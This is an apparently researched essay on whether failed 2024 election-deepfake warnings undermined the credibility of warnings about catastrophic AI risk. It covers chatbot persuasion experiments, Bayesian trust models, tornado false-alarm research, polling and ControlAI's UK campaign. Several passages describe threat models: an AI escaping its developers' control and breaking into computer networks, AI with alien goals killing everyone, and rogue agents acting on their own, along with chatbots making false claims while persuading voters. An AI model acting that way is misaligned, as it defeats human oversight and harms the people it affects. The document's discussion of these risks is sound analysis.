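The final row of the table is closer to the case of sexual deepfakes, because turning an ordinary photograph into a convincing fake nude depends almost entirely on AI. Many of their makers are teenagers who couldn't do it by hand, so the share remade might be well below half. A duty on developers could therefore prevent many sexual deepfakes while doing little about election misinformation. ControlAI and its allies had mostly emphasized sexual images, so the small figure for elections is a weaker objection to their proposal than it first appears.

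### Chatbots that argue with voters

AI can also try to persuade people through conversation, without fabricating images or recordings. In December 2025, Nature and Science published two large sets of experiments on this. Participants rated a candidate or policy on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again.

The Nature experiments, by David Rand of Cornell University and colleagues, were about real elections. The American one had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that when the chatbots concentrated on policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, about four times the effect of ads that researchers had tested in the previous two presidential elections.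 Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

These are changes in how people feel about a candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the American chatbots seldom moved people enough to change how they planned to vote. Rand says in AFP's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 respondents switched their stated choice in the United States, compared with roughly one in 10 in Canada and Poland. About a third of the American shift in attitudes remained a month later.

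The *Science* experiments covered 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, reports that conversations with a chatbot shifted people by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

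The researchers also tested what made the chatbots persuasive:

- A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.
- Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.
- Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is a reason to doubt that precise targeting will transform AI ads.
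- Extra training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced more false ones. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of settings. But the false claims did not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

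Later work suggests that the best models can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than selected experts who had strong incentives to win.

### Whether a different warning was right

Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he worried about AI persuading people one at a time, and the experiments show that it can. His term "interactive disinformation" was less accurate, since an AI can persuade people with mostly true claims. The results also don't support Gary Marcus's warning about "persuasive lies", because the lies didn't measurably increase persuasion.

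The experiments don't show that chatbots changed any election. Researchers recruited participants online and paid them to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot voluntarily. If one in 25 people switched sides after a conversation and only a third of them stayed switched, in line with the American figures, a campaign would need conversations with about 750,000 people to gain 10,000 lasting votes. Many of the people it most wanted to persuade would end the chat. They might also resist a chatbot that seemed partisan, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less persuaded by an AI they think is biased.

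*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned 5,198 people either to talk with a chatbot about immigration or to watch a video of a human advocate. The researchers concluded that AI could persuade each person as well as a human, but that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily because showing someone a video is cheap. The difficulty of reaching people therefore limits persuasive chatbots too, at least when a campaign has to find the audience.

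Popular AI products are the most plausible way for AI to get past the limits that Kapoor and Narayanan described, because they already have an audience. A consultants' survey before the midterms, reported by Xinhua, found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Campaign groups on the left and right had begun studying what chatbots said about candidates, and one left-wing group offered a tool for influencing the answers. The experiments tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so they can't show how much answers to voters' factual questions matter.

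The usual remedies for deepfakes would do little about persuasion by chatbots. Participants in the experiments already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label would not have removed the effect, and a ban on deceptive images would not apply to a mostly accurate conversation. None of the 2024 campaigns against deepfakes had asked for rules about persuasive chatbots.

In the Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) argued that regulation should cover how developers train and optimise their models as well as what the models tell people. They expected limits on political outreach and transparency about training goals to become essential. Such a duty on developers suits persuasive chatbots better than it suited fake videos, because training can make a model considerably more persuasive and outsiders cannot easily see what a company trained it to do. But a campaign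 or foreign government could still train a small open-weight model for persuasion without the original developer's help.

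## How a failed warning bears on belief in a larger one

Someone who heard in 2023 that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections, and then saw little disruption, has some reason to doubt the next alarming claim about AI. The failed warning is evidence about the judgment of the people who gave it, though not direct evidence about whether advanced AI could kill most of humanity. It therefore matters most to listeners who have to take the larger claim on trust.

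People do reason this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of catastrophic AI risk, has admitted he was wrong about AI's effect on radiology jobs. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) used the admission to argue against AI "doomerism" in general. Radiology jobs have little to do with whether people can control a superintelligent machine, but Hinton made forecasts about both.

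### The inference in numbers

Suppose a listener can't judge the arguments about catastrophic AI risk and relies on one advocate's word. The numbers below are purely illustrative. The listener begins with a trust of 0.6, meaning a 60% probability that the advocate is a reliable judge of AI risks. Even good judges sometimes give warnings that fail, so a reliable advocate would issue one like the election warning with probability 0.3. An unreliable advocate would do so with probability 0.7. When the warning fails, Bayes' rule gives the listener's new trust:

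(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The listener also thinks the larger claim is 20% likely if the advocate is reliable and 2% likely otherwise. Belief in the larger claim therefore changes as follows:

- Before the failure: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%
- After the failure: 0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 2% ≈ 9%

Trust falls by about a third, and belief in catastrophe by slightly less. A second failure of the same kind would reduce trust to 0.22 and belief to about 6%. Belief can't drop below 2% no matter how many warnings fail, which is what the listener would believe if they gave the advocate's word no weight.

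The result depends on the gap between 0.3 and 0.7. If reliable and unreliable advocates were equally likely to issue a failed warning, the failure wouldn't change the listener's trust. The result also depends on how much the listener relies on the advocate. A computer scientist who has studied the arguments might put the larger claim at 15% if the advocate is reliable and 10% if not. The same loss of trust would lower that person's belief only from 13% to 12%.

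Psychologists have tested parts of this reasoning. In the experiment reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, "psychics" predicted lottery results, and participants changed their beliefs much more when the psychic had an accurate record. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* compares two Bayesian models of trust. In both, an unexpected claim lowers the listener's trust in its source and makes the source's next claim less convincing. In one model, listeners ignore very unreliable sources, while in the other they may believe the opposite of what those sources say. If so, a discredited advocate could do the cause more harm by speaking than by staying silent. That seems most likely when listeners already regard the advocate as a political opponent.

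### When the inference fails

The fall from 12.8% to 9% assumes that the advocate gave the warning, stated it firmly, and was simply wrong about something closely related to the larger claim. Changing any of these assumptions makes the fall smaller:

| What the listener believes | Trust afterwards | Belief in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate gave a firm warning and was wrong | 0.39 | 9.0% |
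| Someone else gave the warning | 0.60 | 12.8% |
| The advocate had put the chance of harm at 5% | 0.59 | 12.6% |
| There is a one in four chance that precautions averted the harm | 0.49 | 10.8% |
| Only half of the lost trust applies to the larger claim | 0.50 | 10.9% |

**Someone else gave the warning.** Gary Marcus, the World Economic Forum and the press made the boldest claims about elections, while FLI and ControlAI mostly described a danger. A listener who knows this has little reason to trust FLI or ControlAI less. Listeners who can't tell the speakers apart may trust all of them less, which is somewhat reasonable if the speakers relied on the same evidence.

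**The warning was conditional or gave a low probability.** Someone who says that deepfakes will do serious harm unless governments act has not predicted what will happen if they do. Governments and companies took some action before the 2024 elections, so the elections only partly tested the warning.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* points out that when someone warns of an unlikely harm, the harm should usually not occur. Suppose that harm occurs 5% of the time when a reliable advocate gives it a 5% chance, and never when an unreliable advocate does. An uneventful election is then 95% likely if the advocate is reliable and certain if the advocate is unreliable, so a single one is weak evidence of unreliability. About 17 such failures would damage trust as much as the single failed warning in the original example.

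This defence is open to abuse, since an alarmist could issue any number of warnings and call each one unlikely. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, recognises the problem and suggests scoring a person's or a movement's predictions over time. The election warnings would be difficult to score, because most of the people who gave them used words like "may" and "could" without a number. Neither they nor their critics can now show whether they meant 5% or 90%.

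If **precautions averted the harm**, the warning was right, and the listener should trust the advocate more. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that a correct warning would have raised trust to 0.78, using the original probabilities in reverse. It is an average weighted by the one in four chance that precautions averted the harm. For elections, that chance may be too high, since AI had no visible effect on the midterm results even after several precautions had weakened.

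The warnings about election deepfakes and about losing control of advanced AI rest on different premises. The election warnings depended on how voters would respond to fakes. For advanced AI to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, developers have to build a system more capable than people, fail to give it safe goals, and be unable to stop it. Someone who misjudged voters could therefore still be right about advanced AI. Both warnings do assume, however, that AI improves quickly and that governments react slowly.

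This last defence has a drawback, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) help to explain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained with current methods would develop alien goals and kill everyone once it was powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also reject the book's claim that people will have only one chance to get the most powerful systems right, because they expect AI to become powerful gradually, giving developers time to find and fix problems.

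A commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If that is correct, uneventful elections are no evidence against the larger claim. But people who can't check a claim against events have to rely more on those making it, so the advocates' record matters more. Advocates can reasonably say that deepfakes and superintelligence are different subjects, but they can't expect people to ignore their record on deepfakes, where their predictions could be checked.

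### Forecasts of capability and of social effect

The election warnings included forecasts of both what AI would be able to do and how that would affect society. The capability forecast was right, but no fake is known to have decided an election. The complaint that "they were wrong about elections" is therefore about predicting social effects.

Most people have recently made the opposite mistake about AI capabilities by underestimating them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

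| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
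| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and several were his own, but the errors on capability are too large for that to explain. The table also shows that social effects don't all happen at the same speed. AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, while the effects on the whole economy stayed small, as most forecasters had predicted.

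Marcus overestimated AI's effect on voters and underestimated its ability in mathematics, which illustrates why one kind of forecast is a poor guide to the other. In 2025, according to Todd, he called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

How well people who worry about superintelligence have predicted AI's capabilities is a better test of whether they understand AI than anyone's record on elections. The scenario *AI 2027* described a very fast path to superintelligence and included many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but Todd also ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

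Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan explain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) why the two kinds of forecast can diverge. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being autonomous agents. In 2023 they had also doubted the election warnings. By the reasoning in the Bayesian example, that success should raise trust in their forecasts too, though mainly in those about social effects.

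Most of the case for catastrophic AI risk depends on AI surpassing people at science, strategy and computer hacking. Todd's results weaken the objection that dangerous systems must be many decades away, but they are not evidence that such systems would have harmful goals. High scores don't settle the question of capability either, because taking control from humans would be a long, open-ended task, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced.

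The case depends more on social effects in some scenarios than in others. If people gradually handed companies, armies and governments over to AI, the slow pace of organisations would give them time to notice problems and change course. An AI system that escaped its developers' control and broke into computer networks by itself wouldn't need any organisation to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues write that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' assumption that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. The elections are modest evidence against that assumption, because people with very convincing fakes still had to reach and persuade voters. This evidence applies more to scenarios in which AI has to persuade millions of people than to those in which it only needs access to a few machines.

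### False alarms about the weather

Researchers have studied the effect of failed warnings most closely in weather forecasting. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area and time the warning covers. False alarms may lead people to stop responding to warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect, but the evidence for it is mixed.

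The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which studied deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other factors, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The study didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings, so something else about those areas could explain part of the difference.

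Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 storms or warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

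*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. In a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. But the average ratio in the participants' counties was already about 87%, so the study could show little about the effect of a much worse record.

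Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than surveys can. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons. An extreme season would wipe out the points unless the participant had bought protection. Before each season, participants saw a forecast and stated how much they would pay for protection. One group received false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, compared with 13% in a group with accurate forecasts. When both groups received a warning in the tenth season, the group with more false alarms offered an average of 305 points, and the other group offered 330.

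That is a fall of about 8% after roughly four false alarms, compared with a 29% fall in belief after one failed warning in the Bayesian example. The figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the example's invented numbers may exaggerate how harshly people react. The probability in the forecast affected participants' offers more than the forecaster's record did.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also found that adding a probability to a forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. Their participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer program that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*,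 the study had 354 participants, and the researchers did find a moderate cry-wolf effect between groups whose false-alarm rates differed more.

People's impressions of a forecaster can differ greatly from the forecaster's actual record. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys estimated that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the county's actual ratio. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less and were less willing to act on a hypothetical warning. Trust and perceived accuracy probably influence each other, so it is hard to tell from a survey which came first.

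The reason for a false alarm also matters to people. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause. Lim and colleagues' participants mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and no angrier than during the warning. Experts can be forgiving too. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people living near La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, but the feared eruption never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn before deadly eruptions, such as that of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, drew lasting criticism.

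### How far the weather research applies to AI

The weather studies suggest that failed warnings usually reduce trust somewhat without destroying it, and that stating a probability helps. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that the agencies can limit scepticism by being open. An AI safety advocate could apply these findings by saying how likely a harm is and admitting afterwards if it did not occur.

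The comparison with tornado warnings is less reliable in other ways. A failed tornado warning is evidence about the next one, which comes from the same agency using the same methods. Election and extinction warnings concern different dangers and often come from different people, so a failed election warning should reduce trust less. But the Weather Service regains trust whenever a tornado it predicted arrives. Advocates can't regain trust that way with human extinction, so they depend on smaller predictions that people can check.

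Unlike tornado warnings, AI warnings also have organised opponents. AI companies may lose a great deal if governments act on warnings about superintelligence, so they have a reason to remind people of every forecast that failed. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family about an hour, whereas a ban on training the most powerful systems could cost companies billions and delay useful inventions, so people may reasonably demand a better forecasting record from someone who proposes one.

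They can also demand too much. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) argues that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe does extreme harm. The Bayesian example supports this concern. If a precaution would reliably prevent the catastrophe and costs one-twentieth as much as the harm, it is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 5%, so the listener whose belief fell from 12.8% to 9% should trust the advocate less but still want the precaution.

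## Whether claims of catastrophic AI risk lost credibility

Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell mostly before the November 2024 election and rose after it. If the failed election warnings had caused the fall, it should have come after the election. In Britain, roughly as many MPs signed a statement about extinction risk in 2026 as had signed one about deepfakes in 2024. Prominent critics attacked AI safety advocates, but usually for reasons unrelated to elections. The failed warnings may still have slightly reduced trust in the advocates, but so much else about AI changed between 2024 and 2026 that a small loss would be hard to detect.

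### Seven polls with the same question

The best evidence on public opinion comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". From March 2024 it also published answers on whether AI's effect on society would be positive or negative.

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Expect a negative effect on society |
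|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | No figure |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | No figure |
| March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | 42% |
| Late November 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 46% |

The first survey, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), took place less than two weeks after FLI published its pause letter, when extinction was in the news. Concern was already slightly lower when YouGov repeated the question that November. By YouGov (2024), it had dropped seven points, more than the survey's margin of error of about four. The American, British and Indian elections of 2024 had not yet happened, so people had not seen warnings about election deepfakes fail. If anything, the fake Biden call in January had made those warnings look right. Concern more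 likely dropped because extinction was getting less attention than in the spring of 2023.

YouGov began its next survey three weeks after the presidential election and found the lowest figure in the series, 36%, down three points from March. Each survey had a margin of error of about four points, so the true change could have been from a fall of almost nine points to a rise of almost three. The election may have damaged the credibility of extinction warnings, but these polls can't establish that it did.

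People had also become more relaxed about AI in general. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society fell by eight percentage points between March and late November 2024. An uneventful election might have reassured some people. People were also getting used to the technology. The share who ever used AI tools rose from 51% to 59% over the same period, and frequent users tend to be more optimistic about AI.

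The dip was short, whatever its cause. Concern about extinction was still at 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) but had risen six points by June. YouGov (2026) found it within a point of its level before the dip. The nine-point rise since the election is too large to be sampling error.

The two surveys in 2023 covered all adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens. In April 2023, the question also followed two others, which may have influenced the answers. However, a second YouGov survey later that month also found that nearly half of Americans were concerned, so the questionnaire probably does not explain the high starting figure.

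Liberals and conservatives also followed different trends, which the national figures don't show. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same elections, and neither shows the lasting loss of belief that a false alarm might have caused. The change among liberals may have as much to do with their view of the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry as with AI itself.

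### Whether people thought the deepfake warnings had failed

Concern about deepfakes remained high, though it should have been the first to fall if voters had decided that the election warnings were a false alarm. The share of Americans who were very concerned about AI spreading misleading video and audio deepfakes rose from 58% in March 2025 to 63% that June, according to YouGov (2025), and was still 63% in April 2026. That was the highest figure for any of the 15 possible harms in the April survey, compared with 18% for extinction.

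These figures begin four months after the election, so they could have missed a brief drop. They cover scams and sexual images as well as politics. But they suggest most people never concluded that the danger from deepfakes was made up. Ordinary voters kept seeing fake videos online and thought the warning had been about right, even if researchers who had catalogued the fakes of 2024 might have seen a failed forecast.

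Developer obligations also stayed popular. In April 2026, a year and a half after the election that deepfakes had been expected to disrupt, YouGov asked Americans who should be legally responsible if an AI system produced defamatory content. Only 25% chose the user alone, while 18% chose only the company that created the system and 49% chose both. Two-thirds wanted the developer to bear at least some of the responsibility.

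### What other pollsters found

No other pollster has such a useful series on extinction, but several have repeated more general questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. The share more excited than concerned was 11% in August 2024, 10% in June 2025 and 9% in June 2026. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2025, and 52% were in 2026. The public evidently didn't become more enthusiastic about AI after an election in which it did little visible harm.

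Young adults' views shifted more. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. YouGov's results show a similar dip and recovery, though someone can believe AI is harmful overall without expecting it to kill anyone.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 28-point gap between this and YouGov's 45% six months earlier does not show that concern rose by that much, because many more people will worry that something *could* threaten survival than that it *will* end the human race. Quinnipiac also did its survey after widely reported warnings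 about rogue AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Still, the September polls are evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, which should have made people more indifferent to new warnings. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in a week of new warnings about AI.

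Most voters who believe in the danger do not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported for the magazine The Argument that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a leading issue. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. A failed warning may lead people to give a claim less weight when they vote, even if they still agree with it in surveys. But without the same question from 2023, it is unclear whether the gap between belief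 and priority has grown.

### What else made people worry about AI

Several other events between 2024 and 2026 probably increased concern about AI, and any of them could have hidden a loss of trust in the people who warn about it.

AI systems improved quickly, so someone who no longer trusted Hinton or FLI could still have been alarmed by using a 2026 model at work or reading about what one had done.

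Fear of unemployment also grew, but it explains the pessimism about AI in 2026 better than it explains the spring of 2025, when concern about extinction began to recover. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. On a different question, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But in YouGov's surveys, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising.

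Data centres gave people a reason to dislike AI that was unrelated to its capabilities. In a poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts at 24% and job losses at 21%. People angry about their electricity bills may answer every question about AI more pessimistically, including questions about extinction.

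The security incidents and warnings about rogue agents that preceded the September 2026 polls were closer to what AI safety advocates had predicted, so they may have restored trust in the advocates as well as raising concern about AI. A poll that measures only concern can't separate the two effects.

### The experiment on competing worries

The entry-point strategy assumed that worry about one AI harm could support action on another. But critics of extinction warnings had long argued that doomsday stories distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised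 its benefits, and then measured their concerns about AI.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms throughout. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

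*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the result but objects to Hoes's description of extinction risk as "sci-fi doom". The essay points out that if Hoes was biased, it was against people who warn of extinction, and her finding helped them. That makes the finding more convincing.

Judging by the experiment, Leahy and his allies probably didn't weaken concern about deepfakes by talking openly about extinction. The deepfakes campaign probably didn't draw attention away from extinction either, since worrying about one risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. But Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to headlines about possible harms, and none of their groups learned that an earlier warning had failed. Concern about both risks could still fall if one of them came to look mistaken, even if it had risen for both while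 they seemed plausible.

### What the critics said

The argument that AI safety advocates were wrong about elections, and so should not be believed about extinction, is surprisingly hard to find in the attacks on them that got the most attention in 2026. Silicon Valley's super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money, labelled the advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

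Sacks and Lehane complained that people believed the warnings too much. If the elections had discredited the advocates, Sacks would have had little reason to blame them for the public mood, and could have reminded people of what had not happened in 2024.

Other critics cited different failed predictions, or none. Bolt's Townhall article relied on Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists, and the founders of Mechanize objected that the case for extinction risk made no testable predictions about earlier systems. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to connecting the two subjects, because they doubted both the election warnings and the usual picture of superintelligence. But their doubts about superintelligence rest on a general theory of how technology spreads, which they would presumably hold even if the warnings about the 2024 elections had proved correct.

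The Inquirer also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. They think these forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. AI's progress during 2026 has weakened the first objection. The elections seemed to illustrate the second, but the experts in the article don't mention them.

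A handful of critics, most with a stake in the industry, is too small a sample to show how often people used the argument on social media or in meetings with officials. Companies might avoid it if they had made similar warnings. OpenAI and its chief executive had warned about AI and elections, so the company could hardly ridicule others for doing the same.

### ControlAI's second campaign in Parliament

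In December 2024, a month after the American election, ControlAI began asking British lawmakers to support binding regulation because of extinction risk. If the failed warnings had badly damaged its credibility, the group should have noticed then. It had the support of 112 lawmakers by February 2026 and 125 by 5 May.

| Supporters | Deepfakes statement, 2024 | Extinction statement, February 2026 | Extinction statement, May 2026 |
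|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 41 | 35 | About 46 |
| All UK legislatures | 63 | 112 | 125 |

The total had nearly doubled, but the number of MPs had hardly changed. In February, a sceptic counted the 35 MPs, pointed out that the Commons has 650 members, and searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or statements about deepfakes, the sexualised images that Grok had made, or data centres' effect on the climate. Five is a very small sample, and an MP may care about something without posting about it. But the result suggests that some signatories had added extinction to more familiar complaints about AI.

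The wording of the statement also makes it easier to sign. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and the heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. An MP can agree that they said so without agreeing with them. Signatories do endorse the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, which is serious but less alarming than a claim about extinction. Because the statement relies on the authority of scientists and executives, it can also win the signature of an MP who doesn't particularly trust ControlAI.

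Supporters of the campaign make a stronger case from its speed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They concluded that ControlAI, with about three staff working on Parliament, was at or near the top of the group for how fast it recruited. Their figures look different when they include only MPs:

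| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters a month | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | About 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, on a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, on an EU referendum | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, on a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

By this measure, ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour and was much slower than the People's Pledge. MPs could support the Big Ask just by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little, but that campaign ended with a law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, because the other three campaigns were about subjects that every MP already knew. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

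The comparison is more favorable to ControlAI on another point, because it describes the group as starting with no parliamentary contacts, although dozens of legislators had backed its deepfakes campaign earlier the same year. The July 2024 general election removed many but not all of them. John McDonnell, a Labour MP who had signed the deepfakes statement, later signed the one on extinction too. This is what the entry-point strategy was supposed to achieve, though he might have signed the second statement without the first.

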